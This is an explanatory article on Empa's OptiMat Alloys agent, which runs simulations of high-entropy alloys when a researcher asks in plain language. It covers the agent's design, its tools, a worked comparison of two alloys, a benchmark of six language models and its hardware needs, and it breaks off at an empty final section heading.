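# OptiMat Alloys: a conversational AI agent that runs simulations of multi-metal alloys

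## The Empa agent and the problem it addresses

OptiMat Alloys is an AI agent that runs computer simulations of metal alloys to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Yang Hu and Vladyslav Turlo developed it at Empa, the Swiss Federal Laboratories for Materials Science and Technology. A researcher downloads the program, asks about a mixture of metals and receives its calculated properties, such as stiffness or expansion on heating, with figures and a written explanation. The agent specialises in high-entropy alloys, which combine four or more elements in comparable proportions. It is the first agent on a platform called OptiMat Chat.

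Hu and Turlo first described the system in a preprint dated 23 April 2026 and revised it under a new title on 1 May. The first notice for a wider public came on 7 September, when GGBA, the economic promotion agency for western Switzerland, gave the agent a few paragraphs in a report on the reorganisation of Empa's campus in Thun (GGBA's *Empa in Thun splits into two labs for materials and metals* (2026)). Empa issued its own press release on 17 November through the German science news service idw (idw's *Der digitale Materialwissenschaftler* (2026)), and a trade news site published the English text a day later (AZoM's *Conversational AI Agent Automates Computational Simulations for Multi-Metal Alloy Discovery* (2026)).

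According to Empa, the agent selects suitable simulation tools, runs workflows that Hu and Turlo defined in advance, and writes up the results for experts to review. Users need no code or complicated settings, and every result is stored in a database for reuse. Empa presents the agent as a way to give future experiments a theoretical foundation, not as an inventor of alloys or a substitute for a specialist. GGBA reports that Turlo regards the output as a starting point for experts rather than a publishable result. Empa plans further agents for ceramics, metal oxides and amorphous materials. The simulations run on the user's own computer, as the German release states of the whole program, but the language model that processes the questions may run either there or on a remote server.

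### Alloys with no main ingredient

An alloy is a metal that contains more than one element. Bronze is copper with some tin. Steel is iron with a little carbon, and even stainless steel, which has a good deal of chromium and often nickel, is mostly iron. For most of the history of metallurgy, people took one metal, or at most two, as the base and adjusted its properties with small additions.

A high-entropy alloy has several principal elements instead of a single base. *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (Peivaste and Belouettar, 2026) gives the usual definition as four or more, each typically making up 5 to 35% of the alloy, and traces the field to 2004 papers by Yeh's group and Cantor's group. Hu and Turlo also use the wider term "multi-principal element alloy". Empa lists possible uses including high-temperature structural parts, coatings, catalysts and magnetic components.

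The name refers to the entropy of mixing, a measure of the number of ways the atoms can be arranged among the available places. If element *i* makes up a fraction *x<sub>i</sub>* of the atoms in a random mixture, the entropy per atom is −*k* Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* ln *x<sub>i</sub>*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplied by the temperature, this gives the amount by which disorder lowers the free energy of the mixture, and a lower free energy means a more stable material. At 1,000 kelvin, disorder lowers the free energy of a bronze with one tin atom in ten by about 28 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. The reduction is about 119 meV for four metals in equal parts and about 139 meV for five. So a mixture can be stable at high temperature even if its elements would have a lower energy apart. But this effect is not always large enough to keep the metals mixed. Some metals attract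 each other strongly enough to form separate compounds, and others do not mix, so each new combination needs its own calculation or experiment.

The atoms in a solid metal sit in a regular pattern, and three patterns account for most metals:

- In the face-centred cubic arrangement (FCC), atoms occupy the corners of a cube and the middle of each face, and every atom has twelve nearest neighbours. Copper and nickel have this structure.
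- In the body-centred cubic arrangement (BCC), atoms occupy the corners and the centre of the cube. Each atom has eight nearest neighbours and the packing is a little looser. Iron at room temperature and tungsten are examples.
- In the hexagonal close-packed arrangement (HCP), the atoms pack as tightly as in FCC, but the layers repeat after every second layer instead of every third. Titanium and zinc have this structure.

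High-entropy alloys can adopt any of these patterns or a combination of them, according to the review *Recent Advances in Additive Manufacturing of Soft Magnetic Materials*. The elements are scattered more or less at random over the sites of the pattern. The pattern strongly affects strength, ductility and magnetism, so anyone who proposes a new composition wants to know early which pattern it will take.

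### What a calculation can tell, and what it costs

The standard way to answer such a question without making the alloy is density functional theory (DFT). The researcher supplies a list of atoms and their positions, and the program returns the energy of that arrangement and the force on each atom. Most other quantities can be worked out by comparing energies. If the same mixture has a lower energy in BCC than in FCC, BCC is more stable at absolute zero. If the energy rises steeply when the block of atoms shrinks or stretches a little, the material is stiff.

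Calculating the energy of a solid takes a lot of computation because the energy depends on the solid's electrons. An exact quantum-mechanical treatment would need a function of the positions of all the electrons at once, which is infeasible for more than a few of them. DFT works instead with the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates. The density and the forces on the electrons determine each other, so the program guesses a density, solves the equations, corrects the guess and repeats until input and output agree. In conventional programs, the computation grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so a block with eight times as many atoms takes about 500 times as much. This is a particular problem for disordered alloys, because a handful of atoms cannot represent a random mixture of five elements, and calculating a property such as stiffness requires many energies.

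Hu and Turlo's agent avoids most of this computation by using machine-learned potentials, neural networks that learn from DFT results and predict energies and forces far faster. But there are too many possible alloys for speed alone to solve the problem.

### The size of the search

Take 67 metals as the available ingredients. The number of ways to choose *k* of them is 67! / (*k*! (67 − *k*)!), which grows quickly:

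| Metals in the alloy | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,211 |
| 3 | 47,905 |
| 4 | 766,480 |
| 5 | 9,657,648 |
| 6 | 99,795,696 |

These figures count only which metals go in, not their proportions. If each of five metals may make up between 5 and 35% of the atoms, in steps of 5%, every five-metal combination allows 1,451 recipes, and the 9.66 million combinations together allow about 14 billion. With steps of 1%, the total is above five trillion. A method that took one minute per recipe would need more than 26,000 years to get through the 14 billion recipes.

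Existing knowledge covers very little of this space. Metallurgists usually start with thermodynamic databases, which software uses to calculate which phases of an alloy are stable at a given temperature. By Hu and Turlo's count, such databases cover 98.8% of two-metal systems (all but about 27 of 2,211) but only 0.0009% of four-metal systems (about seven of 766,480). The four-metal figure somewhat understates what is known, because the software can extrapolate from pairs and triples of metals to larger mixtures, and metallurgists do rely on this. But when no metal dominates the mixture, it is hard to know whether an extrapolation holds without checking it.

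Experiments have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible recipes. Hu and Turlo put the number of compositions reported from experiments at about 1,000. Peivaste and Belouettar work with 4,753 experimental records, but the two numbers need not conflict, since one composition can appear in several records after different treatments. Even the larger number amounts to one record for every three million recipes on the coarse list. In Empa's release, Hu says that the traditional approach of making and examining a few varieties of a material soon reaches its limits with these alloys.

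### A grid of 1.8 million calculations

One response is to calculate as much of the space as possible in advance. The largest such effort considered here comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt and its partners. In *Data‐Driven Design of Mechanically Hard Soft Magnetic High‐Entropy Alloys*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew on 1,842,628 DFT calculations for 45,886 four-metal and 414,771 five-metal alloys made from 42 elements. They were looking for metals that resist deformation but are easy to magnetise and demagnetise, a combination of interest for electrical machines.

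The total is exactly four times the number of alloys because the group considered each alloy in four cases. According to *High-Throughput Design of High Entropy Alloys*, a project description by HKHLR, the high-performance computing centre of the German state of Hesse, these cases covered two crystal types, BCC and FCC, with two magnetic states for each. In the ferromagnetic state the atomic magnets line up, and in the paramagnetic state they point in random directions. Each case involved at least eleven volumes, so the number of single energy evaluations was probably above 20 million.

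A project of this size is possible only because the group used the coherent potential approximation, which replaces the mix of different atoms with one averaged medium instead of modelling the disorder atom by atom. The method adjusts this medium until swapping a real atom into it makes no difference on average, so a very small cell can represent an entire random alloy. For each composition, the calculations gave the preferred crystal type, the resistance to compression, the magnetic moment and an estimate of the Curie temperature, above which a ferromagnet loses its magnetism. HKHLR reports that ferromagnetic BCC phases dominate, especially among the five-metal alloys, and that the screening yielded 15 promising candidates with four metals and 15 with five.

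Anyone with a question about an equal-proportion alloy on this list can look up the answer in the project's interactive interface. The list covers a little under half of the possible sets, since there are 111,930 ways to choose four elements from 42 and 850,668 ways to choose five. HKHLR gives 45,885 four-metal alloys, one fewer than the paper. Both this figure and the 414,771 five-metal alloys exactly match the number of sets that contain at least one of five chosen elements, so the missing sets are those that contain none of them. The five are probably chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt and nickel, given the interest in magnetism. An alloy made only of refractory metals such as tungsten and molybdenum would then not be on the list. The grid is equivalent to about 4% of the 9.66 million five-metal combinations of 67 metals.

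Equal proportions are the more serious restriction. The grid has only one composition for each set of metals, whereas even the coarse list above has 1,451. A later study by Dai and several of the same colleagues showed how much can lie between the grid's points. *Accelerated Design of Mechanically Hard Magnetically Soft High-entropy Alloys* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes exhaustive grids as resource-intensive and inefficient, because much of the effort goes to regions that turn out to be poor. The team instead ran a guided search over ten elements, with free proportions. It began with ten random compositions. A statistical model fitted to their DFT results proposed ten more, and the cycle repeated with each new batch. The search had stopped improving by about the fifteenth round, after some 160 alloys.

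The twenty best candidates from this search lie well away from the equal-proportion grid. Iron and cobalt together make up between 55 and 84% of their atoms, compared with 40% in a five-metal alloy with equal parts. Only two of the twenty keep all five elements within the 5 to 35% range that usually defines a high-entropy alloy, and one of the others contains 0.2% titanium. These are predictions, and Dai and colleagues name laboratory synthesis as the next step. But the predictions suggest that a grid of equal proportions can miss the compositions an engineer would want.

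The grid also contains no HCP structures and no alloys with six or more metals. Its energies are for absolute zero, and HKHLR attributes some disagreements with published crystal structures to this, since a small energy difference between two phases can change sign on heating. The averaged medium also cannot represent short-range order, in which some elements are neighbours more or less often than they would be by chance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their guided search, which used the same approximation, and add that the search does not cover the effects of microstructure and processing. Hu and Turlo's own method shares some of these weaknesses, including the inability to represent short-range order.

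### The people who know which alloys to try

Unlike the grid and the guided search, OptiMat Alloys calculates a composition when a user asks for it, in any proportions they specify, and keeps the result in what Hu and Turlo call a living database. The agent leaves it to the user to narrow down the 14 billion recipes, using knowledge of which metals melt together well, which are affordable and what the laboratory can make. The approach therefore depends on making the calculations available to people with that knowledge, who are mostly experimentalists.

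According to Turlo, the difficulty is that researchers who work at the bench have no time to master the simulation software (in the English text on AZoM) or hardly any time (in the German version on idw). Someone who wants the stiffness of a new five-metal alloy must build a suitable block of atoms, choose a method of calculating energies and its settings, prepare the input files, get the software to run, and then recognise whether the output makes physical sense. Much of this must be repeated for the next composition. Hu and Turlo estimate that only 5 to 15% of the people who could contribute alloy data have the programming skills to do so. That is a rough figure, but researchers elsewhere describe the same obstacle. A group at ITMO University in St Petersburg has built an AI assistant for quantum-mechanical calculations of materials. According to ITMO, not every physicist can run such calculations,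 because they require separate training, and even a group with a specialist may wait a whole day for the electronic structure of one complicated material.

Hu and Turlo address this by letting a language model operate the software. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If a user asks for the stiffness of an alloy, it can only give a number that resembles those in its training data, which is of little use for a composition that nobody has studied. An agent is a language model connected to tools, in this case fixed pieces of simulation and database code. The model reads the request and, if a calculation is needed, writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as the elements, their proportions and the crystal type. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model can call another tool with that result, ask the user for missing information,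 or write the answer.

GGBA reports that the scientific results come from the connected tools, databases and validated procedures, and not from the language model alone. A stiffness value from OptiMat Alloys therefore comes from a physical calculation and has the strengths and weaknesses of the method used. The language model can still misread the request and simulate the wrong alloy, or draw a false conclusion from a correct number. An experimentalist who has never run such a simulation may find these errors hard to spot.

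## How a typed question becomes a simulation

The division of labour between language model and simulation code shapes the whole program. Hu and Turlo (2026), in *OptiMat Alloys*, describe it as five layers, all written in Python:

- The interaction layer is a chat page in the web browser. It shows the progress of running calculations, tables, interactive charts and pictures of the atomic structure.
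- The agent layer contains a single agent called Scientist. Hu and Turlo built it with AutoGen, a framework for connecting language models to other software. The language model itself is a replaceable part. The user selects one through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, or through Ollama, which offers open models in the cloud and on the user's own machine.
- The tools layer consists of seven functions that the language model can call.
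- The core computation layer holds the simulation code behind those functions. It arranges the atoms, relaxes the structure (moves the atoms and resizes the block until the forces nearly vanish) and works out the properties.
- The data layer is a database on the user's computer. Each structure has an entry with a random identifier, its results, and a record of the potential and settings that produced them.

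The language model receives only a tool's name, description and annotated list of inputs. The code the tool runs is in the layer below, and the model cannot change it.

The model also receives a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation and define the agent's scope, priorities and expected behaviour. A short prompt was enough for the larger reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This prompt gives the model the role of a simulation assistant, with instructions to search the database before starting a calculation, interpret results scientifically and end each completed exchange with a follow-up question. A smaller model needed detailed rules for choosing tools, chaining them and handling different requests.

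### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks how stiff an alloy of equal parts cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel is. The agent first checks whether the request is within its scope. It covers solid metals with randomly mixed atoms in one of five arrangements: FCC, BCC, HCP, simple cubic and diamond. It can provide their formation energy, atomic spacing, density, stiffness and several thermal properties up to 600 kelvin, so this question qualifies. Optical and electronic properties are out of scope because the machine-learned potentials don't describe electrons. Hu and Turlo also rule out definitive phase diagrams and intend the agent for screening and generating hypotheses.

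Next the agent searches the database for an entry with the same crystal type, the same number of atoms and, within a tolerance, the same composition. Hu and Turlo describe the next step in two slightly different ways. In one passage, the agent runs a calculation only if it finds no stored result. In another, it generates a new structure whenever the user asks for one. The two accounts are compatible if the agent's response depends on how the request is worded, so that a question about the alloy's stiffness returns the stored value, while an instruction to generate the alloy produces a new arrangement of atoms. Generating a new arrangement takes longer, but it also shows how much the result depends on where the atoms happen to sit.

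If the database has no answer, the agent works out which tools it needs and whether it has the essential inputs. In this example, the user has not named a crystal type, so the agent asks for one. Guessing would be unsafe because the same four metals have different properties in FCC and BCC, and the relaxation deliberately preserves the shape of the block so that one structure does not turn into another. A calculation that began with the wrong crystal type would usually return normal-looking results for the wrong material.

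Once the user answers "FCC", the agent makes the first tool call, which builds and relaxes the block of atoms. The tool returns a short summary with the identifier of the new database entry, which the agent passes to the tool that calculates stiffness. On a workstation graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, a block of about 500 atoms takes three to seven minutes to generate and relax, and the stiffness calculation adds 20 to 30 minutes with two of the three families of potentials. The agent checks each result before choosing its next step, so a different result can lead to a different sequence of calls.

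If a tool fails or returns an unphysical result, the agent tells the user and may suggest another approach. It relies partly on fixed code to detect these problems. After relaxation, the program compares each atom's surroundings with the ideal crystal pattern and marks the structure as stable if at least 90% of the atoms match. Other checks test whether the crystal would resist small deformations and vibrations. Detecting any other implausible numbers is left to the language model.

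Finally, the agent returns the results with charts and an explanation. On request, it produces a report with structure images, property tables, a bibliography and files that other simulation programs can read. The report lists the methods, the settings and the version of the potential so that another researcher can repeat the calculation.

### The seven tools

Hu and Turlo list all seven tools in their supplement. The article describes the six jobs in the table below and names the functions for two of them, `recompute_structure` and `generate_report`. One of the other jobs may use two tools, or the article may omit a tool. The inputs in the stiffness and thermal rows follow from how the agent chains its calls.

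| Job | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Build an alloy | Composition and crystal type; optionally the number of atoms, atomic spacing, potential and precision | A relaxed structure with its identifier, atomic spacing, density, formation and mixing energies, and match to the crystal pattern |
| Search the database | Composition, crystal type, number of atoms or other stored properties | Matching entries and their results |
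| Calculate stiffness | A stored structure | Resistance to compression, shear and stretching, variation with direction, and a stability check |
| Calculate thermal properties | A stored structure | Free energy, heat capacity, thermal expansion and resistance to compression from 0 to 600 kelvin |
| Repeat with another potential (`recompute_structure`) | The identifier of a stored structure and the name of the new potential | A new entry linked to the old one, and the differences in energy, density and crystal match |
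| Write a report (`generate_report`) | A stored structure | Images, tables, data files, bibliography and a record of the settings |

A single call to `recompute_structure` loads the relaxed atoms from the database, switches to the new potential, relaxes the structure again in the same two stages, recalculates the energies against reference values for that potential, saves the result and compares it with the original. The language model supplies only the identifier and the name of the potential. Both calculations start from the same arrangement of atoms, so the difference between them comes from the potentials, not from a different random mixture.

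### What the language model may decide

The central design choice is to build validated procedures and their critical settings into the tools, where the language model cannot change them. In Empa's announcement on AZoM, Turlo says that the agent uses the simulation tools "according to the best-practice protocols". The code runs these protocols every time, so following them does not depend on the language model.

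To build the block, the tool starts with the smallest repeating unit of the crystal and decides how many copies to place along each direction. It has to balance the requested composition, the total number of atoms and the shape of the block. In a block of 54 atoms, the share of an element can change only in steps of 1/54, or about 1.9%, so the composition is rarely exact. The shape matters because the simulation repeats the block endlessly in all directions. In a long, thin block, each atom sits close to copies of itself, which distorts both the random mixture and the forces. A newcomer might overlook this, and a language model that wrote its own script might handle it differently each time.

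The relaxation is similar. A fast first stage on the graphics processor brings the atoms close to their final positions. A slower second stage on the main processor then refines them, because numerical noise on graphics hardware can disturb the last small adjustments. Neither the user nor the language model has to specify these stages.

The user must supply the composition and crystal type, since no default would make sense for either. In the interface, the user can also change the potential, the language model and the approximate number of atoms for the session, and the program passes any change on to the agent. The default potential is ORB v3. The default block has about 500 atoms, with options of 48 for quick trials and 2,048 for more careful work.

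The tools have defaults for other inputs, which the agent may change. Relaxation normally continues until no force exceeds 0.001 electronvolts per ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is stricter than a quick comparison of many alloys needs. The search for a well-mixed arrangement of atoms runs for one million steps by default. Hu and Turlo consider this adequate for up to four elements, but an alloy with more may need many more steps, and their methods section gives ten million. The quality of a five- or six-metal model may therefore depend on whether the user or the language model raises this number.

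If the tool receives no value for the atomic spacing, it starts from a weighted average of the spacings in the pure metals and then resizes the block to fit. If it does receive a value, it uses that instead. On this description, a language model that filled in a spacing from memory, with no reason to override the default, could leave the block at the wrong size.

Hu and Turlo also limit what the language model has to read. Raw simulation output goes to the database and the interface, and the model receives only selected results. A block of 500 atoms has 1,500 coordinates, which would take up several thousand tokens, and a stiffness calculation deforms the block in 180 different ways. All this would soon fill the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The model would also have to copy long strings of digits from one step to the next, and might make an error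 each time. Instead, it passes along a short identifier, which the code uses to fetch the exact data.

These measures prevent the model from using a simulation setting that the tool does not accept, skipping the second relaxation stage, or calculating two alloys by incompatible procedures without changing a visible input. They also make the database more useful, because every entry has the same format and comes from the same basic procedure.

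But the code can't detect when the language model misreads a request. Metallurgists often give compositions by weight, while a simulation needs the proportions of atoms. In a mixture of equal weights of chromium and tungsten, only about 22% of the atoms are tungsten, because a tungsten atom is three and a half times as heavy as a chromium atom. If the model overlooks the unit, the tool will simulate the wrong alloy. The model can also select the wrong database entry. One of Hu and Turlo's tests gives it a partial identifier that could refer to more than one structure, and the correct response is to ask which one the user means. The test checks whether the model calls a tool too early, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost points on it.

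Fixed tools also limit the questions that the agent can answer. It can combine its tools freely, but it cannot calculate the energy of a surface or the effect of short-range order unless a tool does so. *Accelerating materials discovery via AI-Agent integration of large language models* (2026) describes a more open approach, in which an agent assembles workflows from the user's prompt instead of relying on rigid pipelines. OptiMat Alloys also chooses the sequence of steps for each request, although Hu and Turlo fixed the procedure within each step. An agent with more freedom could cover more questions, but someone would have to check more of its choices before comparing one result with another.

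### A comparison of two stored alloys

In one example, the agent answers entirely from its database. Hu and Turlo asked it to compare the elastic properties of equal-part CoCrFeNi with those of a tungsten-rich, six-metal BCC alloy, using results from a potential called MACE. The simulated block of the six-metal alloy has 54 atoms: 19 tungsten, 11 molybdenum, 10 chromium, 5 iron, 5 nickel and 4 cobalt. Hu and Turlo had already run calculations on CoCrFeNi to test the agent against published data, and on the six-metal alloy to compare it with an experimental thin film.

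The agent found entries for both alloys, averaged ten stored arrangements of atoms for each, and displayed the averages side by side without running a new simulation. The table covered six quantities, including the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, and the shear modulus, which measures resistance to a change of shape. The agent reported that the bulk modulus of the six-metal alloy was 48% higher. Hu and Turlo confirm this figure, and it agrees with the averages elsewhere in their paper, which are 258 gigapascals for the six-metal alloy and 173 or 174 for CoCrFeNi, depending on the size of the block.

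The instruction to use MACE mattered because the default potential, ORB, gives CoCrFeNi a bulk modulus of only 144 gigapascals. Comparing this with the MACE value for the other alloy would have given a difference of 79%. The database records which potential produced each result, so a careful search can avoid mixing potentials. But Hu and Turlo do not list the potential among the criteria for deciding whether a stored structure matches a new request, so a user who does not specify a potential depends on the agent to keep the two sets of results separate.

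The paper's averages for these alloys come from fifteen arrangements, not ten, and Hu and Turlo do not explain why. They may have asked the question before all the calculations had finished, or the search may return a limited number of entries. They also say that the agent did the averaging, but not whether code or the language model did the arithmetic. If the model did it, twenty sets of results passed through its context window, and this step lacked the protection that the tools give to the simulations.

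The agent went wrong when it explained the figures. It used two common indicators of ductility, a metal's ability to deform without breaking. Poisson's ratio describes how much a material narrows when stretched, and the Pugh ratio is the bulk modulus divided by the shear modulus. The agent drew contradictory conclusions from the two ratios, although both supported the same one. Their agreement was to be expected, because Hu and Turlo's formulas calculate Poisson's ratio from the same two moduli, and it rises whenever the Pugh ratio does. The paper's averages put both alloys on the ductile side of the usual threshold, with the six-metal alloy further from it.

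A metallurgist might question that answer even if it were consistent. CoCrFeNi is known for its ductility, whereas more than half of the atoms in the six-metal alloy are tungsten or chromium, which are brittle at room temperature when pure. The indicators are rules of thumb that ignore cracks, grain boundaries and impurities. A useful explanation would have reported what the two ratios suggest, then warned against relying on them to choose the six-metal alloy for its ductility.

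So the fixed tools kept the numbers sound, but they didn't constrain what the language model wrote about them. An experimentalist who knows a lot about how alloys behave may still not know that these two ratios contain the same information. The mistake would have been easier to miss if only one of the contradictory statements had appeared.

Hu and Turlo suggest retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. The program would search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and add them to the model's input. A passage could explain that the two ratios rise together, give the threshold and list the materials for which the rule is unreliable. This would probably help with the example above, but the model could still misapply the passage. For simple rules, it would be more dependable to follow the logic of the existing tools and have the code return the verdict along with the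 numbers. Retrieval is better suited to questions that need judgement, such as whether to use a rule of thumb at all for a tungsten-rich alloy.

### One agent or several

The same mistake is also relevant to Hu and Turlo's decision to use a single agent. Many earlier systems used a team of agents, in which a planner divides up the request, several executors carry out the parts and a critic reviews the work. In a team for molecular simulations, one agent might build the structure, another write the input files, a third submit them to a computing cluster and a fourth analyse the output, with an administrator handing out the tasks.

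In Hu and Turlo's view, teams of agents mostly made up for the weaknesses of earlier language models. Those models answered in a single pass, so they were more likely to invent facts, plan badly or call tools incorrectly, and exchanges between agents gave them a chance to correct themselves. They also had small context windows and often lost track of instructions in a long text, so it made sense to give each agent only a few tools. Newer reasoning models reason before they answer and are trained to follow instructions and call tools, and some have context windows of close to a million tokens. A single agent can therefore handle a request from the first question to the final explanation. It is also easier to test and repair, because all the instructions are in one system prompt and one set of tool descriptions.

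The argument for a single agent is convincing for running simulations. With only seven tools and a narrow subject, a planner would have little to divide up, and each handover between agents could lose a detail. But Hu and Turlo did not compare their agent with a team. They tested several language models in the same single-agent design on ten tasks, seven of them standard operations and three involving errors. These tasks measure how reliably a model calls tools, not how well it interprets the results. The one published example of an interpretation contains a contradiction.

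A second agent that read the draft answer alongside the data might well have caught the conflict between the two statements about ductility, since doing so requires no new physics. It could also catch a confusion between weight and atomic proportions by comparing the user's question with the inputs of the tool calls. The best time for that check is before the simulation starts, so that a mistake doesn't waste half an hour. The system could check the composition and crystal type without another model by asking the user to confirm a short summary.

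The added time and model calls are not a strong objection to a reviewer. Hu and Turlo report that a cloud model responds in five to ten seconds, far less time than a stiffness calculation takes, although extra calls would use up the free models' daily allowance sooner. Reliability is a more serious concern, because a reviewer based on the same language model may make the same errors or change a right answer to a wrong one. It also could not detect from the text alone that a potential had given a poor stiffness value.

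It needs separate evidence for that. AlloyGraph, an open-source platform for nickel-based superalloys (the heat-resistant metals used in jet engines), runs an analyst agent followed by a reviewer agent, according to AIRi's *AlloyGraph Launches as Open-Source AI Platform*. It weighs machine-learning predictions against physics-based estimates and experimental data, drawing on a collection of 77 measured superalloys. OptiMat Alloys has no comparable collection for most of the alloys its users will ask about, since hardly anyone has measured them. But a reviewer could call its `recompute_structure` tool to check whether a surprising result holds under a different potential. At present, the user has to think to ask for this check.

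## Which language models can run the agent, and on what hardware

The agent's reliability depends partly on which language model the user selects. Hu and Turlo note that few studies have compared models at this kind of scientific tool use. They tested six models on ten tasks, seven of which were ordinary requests and three of which contained a problem, and scored each model out of 100.

### The six-model test

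| Model | Developer's report or announcement | Parameters | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 106 billion | Yes | 95 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | 309 billion | Yes | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | Yes | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 21 billion | Yes | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Undisclosed | No | 90 |

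Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The article names only these five models. Hu and Turlo call GPT-4.1 the strongest of the non-reasoning models, so the sixth was probably also a non-reasoning model with a score no higher than 90.

Most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the three leaders comes from the task with the ambiguous identifier, in which GPT-4.1 called a tool instead of asking which structure the user meant. A full identifier has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, so a user may well type only the first few. Hu and Turlo's database had 491 entries by April 2026. In a database of that size, if a user types the first two characters of an identifier, there is an 85% chance that another entry begins with the same two. With three characters, the chance falls to 11%.

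The harm from calling a tool too early depends on how the tool handles an identifier with several matches. If it rejects the identifier, the early call wastes a few seconds. If it uses the first match, the user may wait half an hour for the stiffness of the wrong alloy.

Hu and Turlo attribute the difference to reasoning. They think recognising the ambiguity takes deliberation and not just pattern matching, and they suggest that reasoning is the key factor in running an agent reliably. This is plausible, since a model that works through a request before acting has a chance to notice that something is missing. But the test is weak evidence for it. If the ten tasks count equally, five points is half the credit for a single task. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may ask the right question on one attempt and not on the next. The article gives only one score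 per model and doesn't show how scores vary over repeated attempts. If GPT-4.1 and the three leaders were equally good, and each asked the right question three times out of four, there would still be a chance of about one in ten that only GPT-4.1 got it wrong.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain the higher scores, because GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model and scored no better than GPT-4.1. Hu and Turlo conclude that a model needs both reasoning and sufficient size. They may be right, but the five scores take only two values, and the models also differ in other ways, such as training data, age and developer, so the effects of reasoning and size can't be isolated. The instructions differed too. GPT-OSS-20B reached 90 only with its long, detailed system prompt, and would probably have scored lower with the short one.

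Testing the same model at different reasoning settings, with perhaps twenty attempts at each task, would have isolated the effect of reasoning. This was possible because users can switch reasoning on and off in GLM-4.5-Air, and GPT-OSS has three levels of reasoning effort.

Free models did at least as well as a paid one. The three best-performing models are also open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Hu and Turlo recommend GPT-OSS-120B as the default.

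All five models are old by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's is Gemini 4, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail these by some months, but they are still well ahead of the models in the table. Hu and Turlo expected this turnover, so they let users replace the language model. Their ten tasks would reveal little about newer models, because the leaders in the table were already only five points short of the maximum score. Harder tasks would be more useful, such as handling a composition given by weight or explaining a result, which is where the agent made its mistake about ductility.

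### Fitting the conversation into memory

A language model on the user's own machine shares limited memory with other programs, which restricts how much text it can handle. Hu and Turlo first ran GPT-OSS-20B locally with a context window of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The system prompt and tool descriptions took up about 3,600 of them. That left roughly 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 English words, for the question, the model's reasoning, the tool results and the answer. The model scored 75 out of 100. It could handle a single question, but a multi-turn conversation was impractical.

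The small window is probably the main reason for the drop from 90 to 75. Compression is a less likely cause. The local model stored most of its parameters in about four bits each instead of the usual sixteen, which can make a model less accurate, but OpenAI trained and released GPT-OSS in this format, so the local copy should have been about as capable as one in a data centre.

The 4,096-token limit was only a default setting, and GPT-OSS-20B can take in about 131,000 tokens. The default was low because the model keeps intermediate results in memory for every token in the window. Hu and Turlo later raised the limit to 32,768 tokens, which is now the default in their program. This leaves about 29,000 tokens for the conversation, nearly sixty times as many as before, and uses only about 0.8 gigabytes more graphics memory. The increase is small partly because half of the model's layers use at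 most the last 128 tokens, so those layers don't need more memory as the conversation grows longer. Hu and Turlo report that conversations of several turns work again, although they give no new score for this set-up.

They ran this second trial on a workstation with 64 gigabytes of main memory and an Nvidia RTX 5000 Ada graphics card with 16 gigabytes. The desktop version of that card has 32 gigabytes and the laptop version has 16, so the machine was probably a portable workstation. The card is an expensive professional model, but some gaming cards also have 16 gigabytes. The language model ran entirely on the graphics card. On a laptop with a 4-gigabyte card, it fell back on the main processor, and each turn took minutes. A stiffness request like the CoCrFeNi example involves about five turns, so the user would wait ten minutes or more for the text alone.

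Hu and Turlo conclude that a card with 16 gigabytes is enough to run both the language model and the machine-learned potentials, but the margin looks narrow. The compressed model takes up about 13 gigabytes on disk and needs a similar amount of graphics memory, plus space for the conversation. If it stays loaded during a simulation, the potential has perhaps two gigabytes to work with. NequIP, the potential that needs the most memory, ran out of memory at 1,372 atoms in a benchmark on the same type of card. Ollama can unload an idle language model and reload it later, which would free the card for the calculation but add a short delay. The article has no timings or maximum block sizes for a simulation that shares the card with a language model, so it would be prudent to test the default block of 500 atoms before relying on this setup.

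Elsewhere in the article, Hu and Turlo are less optimistic. In the passage on installation, they write that tool calls are less reliable when the model runs locally, unless the machine has a data-centre card such as Nvidia's A100 or H100. In the discussion, they describe local models as adequate for simple, single questions but limited by the context window on consumer hardware. The comment about the context window fits the trial with 4,096 tokens and may predate the workstation trial. The warning about tool calls is still partly justified, because the best small model scored five points less than GPT-OSS-120B even without a tight memory limit. GPT-OSS-120B needs more than 60 gigabytes for its parameters alone and fits on an 80-gigabyte card, which also allows bigger blocks of atoms and longer conversations.

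### Installing the program

Hu and Turlo distribute the agent as a Docker container, a package that includes the program and the other software it needs. The user installs Docker, starts the container with a single command and opens the chat page in a browser. This avoids the version conflicts between components that are common in scientific software. The source code is on GitHub for anyone to inspect or change.

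The default set-up also requires the user to register with OpenRouter and Ollama Cloud and get a free key from each, a string of characters that identifies the program to the service. Both services offer free models but limit the number of requests per day. The agent reaches this limit faster than an ordinary chatbot would, because it sends the model another request after every tool call. A user who prefers a local model can skip the registration, since the container already includes an Ollama server.

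Hu and Turlo give OptiMat Alloys a 2 on their own ten-point scale, where 1 means a website with nothing to install. Twenty other agents average 4.8. The score is fair for someone with a suitable computer and permission to install software on it, but many universities and companies give that permission only to their IT departments. The first stage of relaxation uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its graphics cards, so the published computing times apply only to machines with an Nvidia card and a working driver. Empa's statement that users need no code or complicated settings describes the chat page well, but IT staff may have to set up the machine first.

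### What leaves the user's computer

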